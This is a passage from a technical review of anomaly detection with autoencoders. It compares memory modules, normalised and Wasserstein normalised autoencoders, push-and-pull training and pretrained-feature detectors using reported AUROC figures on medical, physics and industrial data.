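GANs look best in the middle column, but that column contains only three GAN studies, and the highest score, 0.77, comes from a data set of 22 patients. The other two studies took their healthy training images from the same data set as the tumours, so they did not test how their detectors handle a change of scanner or hospital. All three also added parts designed for the task, such as a comparison with the opposite side of the brain. Mahé and colleagues find no consistent improvement from simpler to more complex families, and warn that the studies differ too much to attribute differences in score to the type of model. Supervised methods,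 which learn from labelled tumours, now routinely reach Dice scores above 0.90 on the main tumour benchmark.

Results are much worse for small, scattered lesions, and AUROC can hide this. One autoencoder had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.886 on scans of people with multiple sclerosis, but its Dice score was 0.173, even with the threshold chosen on the test scans. The lesions cover so little of the brain that even a low false-positive rate on healthy tissue produces more false positives than true positives.

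### Memory modules

A discriminator is only one way to stop a decoder from rebuilding unfamiliar inputs. MemAE, a memory-augmented autoencoder from 2019, instead restricts what the decoder receives. It stores a fixed number of learned codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$, which act as prototypes of familiar data. When the encoder produces a code, the network compares it with the stored ones and gives the decoder a weighted average of those that match best:

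$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Suppose the stored codes are 0 and 1 in the earlier example, where familiar points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weighted average then lies between 0 and 1, so the network can't rebuild (100, 100) as anything further out than (1, 1). Restricting the encoder's output to a cube also limits the codes, but here the limits depend on the data.

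Averages of stored codes can still decode to something unfamiliar, just as codes between two 8s can decode to a 1. MemAE reduces this risk by setting small weights to zero, so each average uses few prototypes, but two are enough to make a blend. In the table by Yamaç and colleagues, MemAE has a mean AUROC of 0.952 on MNIST and 0.585 on CIFAR-10, below OCGAN on both. MemGAN, which combines a memory with adversarial training, reaches 0.965 and 0.653. These higher scores are only weak evidence for adding a discriminator, because MemAE and MemGAN also differ in other ways and the doubts about borrowed baselines apply to these figures.

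### Normalised autoencoders

A normalised autoencoder attacks the problem more directly, by searching for unfamiliar inputs with low error during training and raising their error. It treats the reconstruction error $E(x)$ as an energy and defines a probability distribution from it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-E(x)}\, dx$$

Inputs with a low error have a high probability. The total probability has to be 1, so the network can't give a high probability to every input. The plain autoencoder for the diagonal data doesn't define such a distribution, because its error is zero along an infinite line, which makes $\Omega$ infinite.

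Training makes the familiar data as probable as possible under $p_\theta$. Nobody can compute $\Omega$ directly for a realistic network, but its gradient only requires samples from $p_\theta$. The loss is then the average error on familiar data minus the average error on those samples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}[E(x')]$$

To get the samples, the method starts from a set of points and moves each one repeatedly towards a lower error, with some random noise $\epsilon_i$ added at every step:

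$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \lambda \nabla_x E(x_i) + \sigma \epsilon_i$$

This method resembles OCGAN's search for bad codes, but it searches among inputs and uses the autoencoder's own error instead of a separate classifier. It also automates Bouman and Heskes's advice to look for novel inputs with low error, and does so while the network can still correct them.

The CMS Collaboration found that models of this kind are hard to train. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* describes its search for semivisible jets, which are sprays of particles that may contain dark matter. The familiar data were 47,000 simulated jets from events with top quarks, with each jet described by eight numbers. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC near 0.5 once training had converged, even when its code was cut from six numbers to two. The AUROC had risen at first and then fallen, so a researcher who picked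 the best epoch using simulated signals would have reported a much better result.

Once the normalised autoencoder's error on familiar jets had stopped falling, it could still lower the loss by continually increasing its error on the samples, so training diverged. The collaboration fixed this by minimising $\log\cosh$ of the difference between the two average errors, which is smallest when they are equal. Detection then improved until about epoch 4,000, but got worse afterwards while the difference stayed near zero.

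Equal average errors don't guarantee that the samples lie in the same place as the data. Suppose the familiar points are 0 and 1, the samples are 0 and 5, and the network rebuilds all of them perfectly. Both average errors are zero, so the loss doesn't reveal that the network has learned to rebuild the unfamiliar point 5. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the samples must move to match the data, does reveal the mismatch. One sample stays at 0 and the other moves from 5 to 1, so the distance is 4 / 2 = 2.

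The collaboration first used the Wasserstein distance to decide when to stop training, because it rose just as detection began to fail. It then trained the network to minimise this distance. The resulting Wasserstein normalised autoencoder trained stably and detected the new jets at least as well as the normalised autoencoder. Retraining it from different starting weights changed its AUROC by less than 0.02. The best AUROC came at the lowest Wasserstein distance, so the stopping rule needs no examples of novel jets. The method also worked when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it doesn't depend on a narrow code to stop it from copying its input.

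The method may be hard to use on images. Training can take up to ten times as long as for a normalised autoencoder, mostly because of the distance calculation, though testing is as fast as with a plain autoencoder. The distance also becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. With $n$ samples, the error shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples. That is 256 times as many for eight numbers, and an infeasible $2^{784}$ times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The collaboration suggested an approximation that averages distances along many single directions, but did not test it or compare its method with an adversarially trained autoencoder.

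### Push-and-pull training

Push-and-pull training trains an autoencoder to repair altered images (the pull) and to keep its output away from them (the push). For the standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues altered familiar images by pasting rotated patches onto them, shuffling their pieces or, for colour photographs, swapping the colour channels. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten seeds. The last column gives the results when a second autoencoder, trained on the codes of the first, is added.

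| Data set | Plain autoencoder | Pull only | Push and pull | With second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 | 0.689 |

Repairing altered images alone produced most of the gain on MNIST, while the push produced nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. The second stage added little. On MNIST, the full method ranks 0.6% of pairs of normal and novel images in the wrong order, about a quarter of OCGAN's rate. It also has no discriminator to balance.

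The comparison with OCGAN on CIFAR-10 is less clear. The push-and-pull detector is far better with cars (0.687 vs. 0.531) and trucks (0.765 vs. 0.554), but slightly worse with birds and deer. The plain autoencoder, which has the same network and also uses labelled anomalies to choose a version, already achieves more than half of the average lead over OCGAN. Yamaç and colleagues also used those anomalies to set the strength of the push, although performance changed little once the push was strong enough.

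The method still relies on reconstruction error, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is about 0.1 lower than those of two other approaches, GeoTrans (0.787) and ARNet (0.788). GeoTrans trains a classifier to identify the rotation, flip or shift applied to a familiar image, and flags images on which the classifier does badly. ARNet removes information such as colour or orientation from images and trains a network to restore it. To rotate a picture of a horse the right way up, a network has to learn something about how horses look, whereas a network that only has to rebuild pixels can do well by learning edges and textures.

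### Features from pretrained networks

The largest gains on photographs came from features that a network had already learned from millions of other images. PANDA, a detector from 2021, starts with an image classifier, adjusts it so that familiar images have similar features, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest familiar ones. Its mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.962, compared with OCGAN's 0.657. PANDA's score needs careful interpretation because the classifier's training images included cars, trucks, dogs and birds, so the left-out classes were not new to the network that supplies its features.

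That objection is weaker for industrial images, because general photo collections contain few scratched metal nuts or badly printed pills. PatchCore (2022) stores the features of small patches from images of defect-free products and scores a test image by the patch that is furthest from anything stored. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.996 on MVTec-AD. Dinomaly (2024) matched that figure with one model for all 15 categories. It is loosely an autoencoder, since it reconstructs the features of a pretrained network, but it has no discriminator. It randomly drops part of the information in its bottleneck to prevent copying. Scores on MVTec-AD are now so high that they barely distinguish good detectors from one another.

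Adversarial training never had a comparable lead on industrial images. *DRL-Guided Neural Batch Sampling for Semi-Supervised Pixel-Level Anomaly Detection* (Khadivi Noghredeh, Safari and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary reconstruction methods have often outperformed GAN-based ones on such images, with more consistent results. This fits the earlier results for DRÆM, which beat GANomaly without a discriminator.

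### When an adversarial autoencoder is still a reasonable choice

A detector with pretrained features is the better starting point for photographs of ordinary objects or products. An adversarially trained autoencoder makes more sense for data that look nothing like photographs, such as programs turned into images, because features learned from photographs may not transfer well. It also suits a single, fairly uniform familiar class with plenty of clean examples. OCGAN performs well when one digit is the familiar class but poorly when nine digits are familiar.

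A second reason to choose an adversarially trained autoencoder is that it produces a rebuilt image, which may help a doctor or an inspector judge an alarm. A distance between features can show roughly where a defect is, but the rebuilt image also shows what the detector predicted there. The discriminator makes this image sharper, which is useful even if it doesn't raise the AUROC. Speed can be another reason. The encoder and decoder each run once per image, with no search for a code and no stored features to compare, so such a system could keep up with a production line for vials.

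If a few examples of real defects are available, it is usually better to use them than to add a discriminator. Khadivi Noghredeh and colleagues trained an autoencoder on defect-free products. They then used five labelled images of each kind of defect to train a second network to learn which patterns of reconstruction error matter. They report an average AUROC gain of 0.08 over recent methods on seven MVTec-AD categories. The comparison is unfair to detectors that train only on defect-free products, but a factory with photographs of past defects has no reason to ignore them.

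Before keeping a discriminator, one should train the same encoder and decoder without it, and again with altered images, using the same rule to choose the final version of each. This comparison takes more runs than most papers report. If the standard deviation of AUROC between runs is 0.018, as in the ten-seed study of SAGEGAN, each detector needs about 26 runs before a true difference of 0.01 is twice its standard error.
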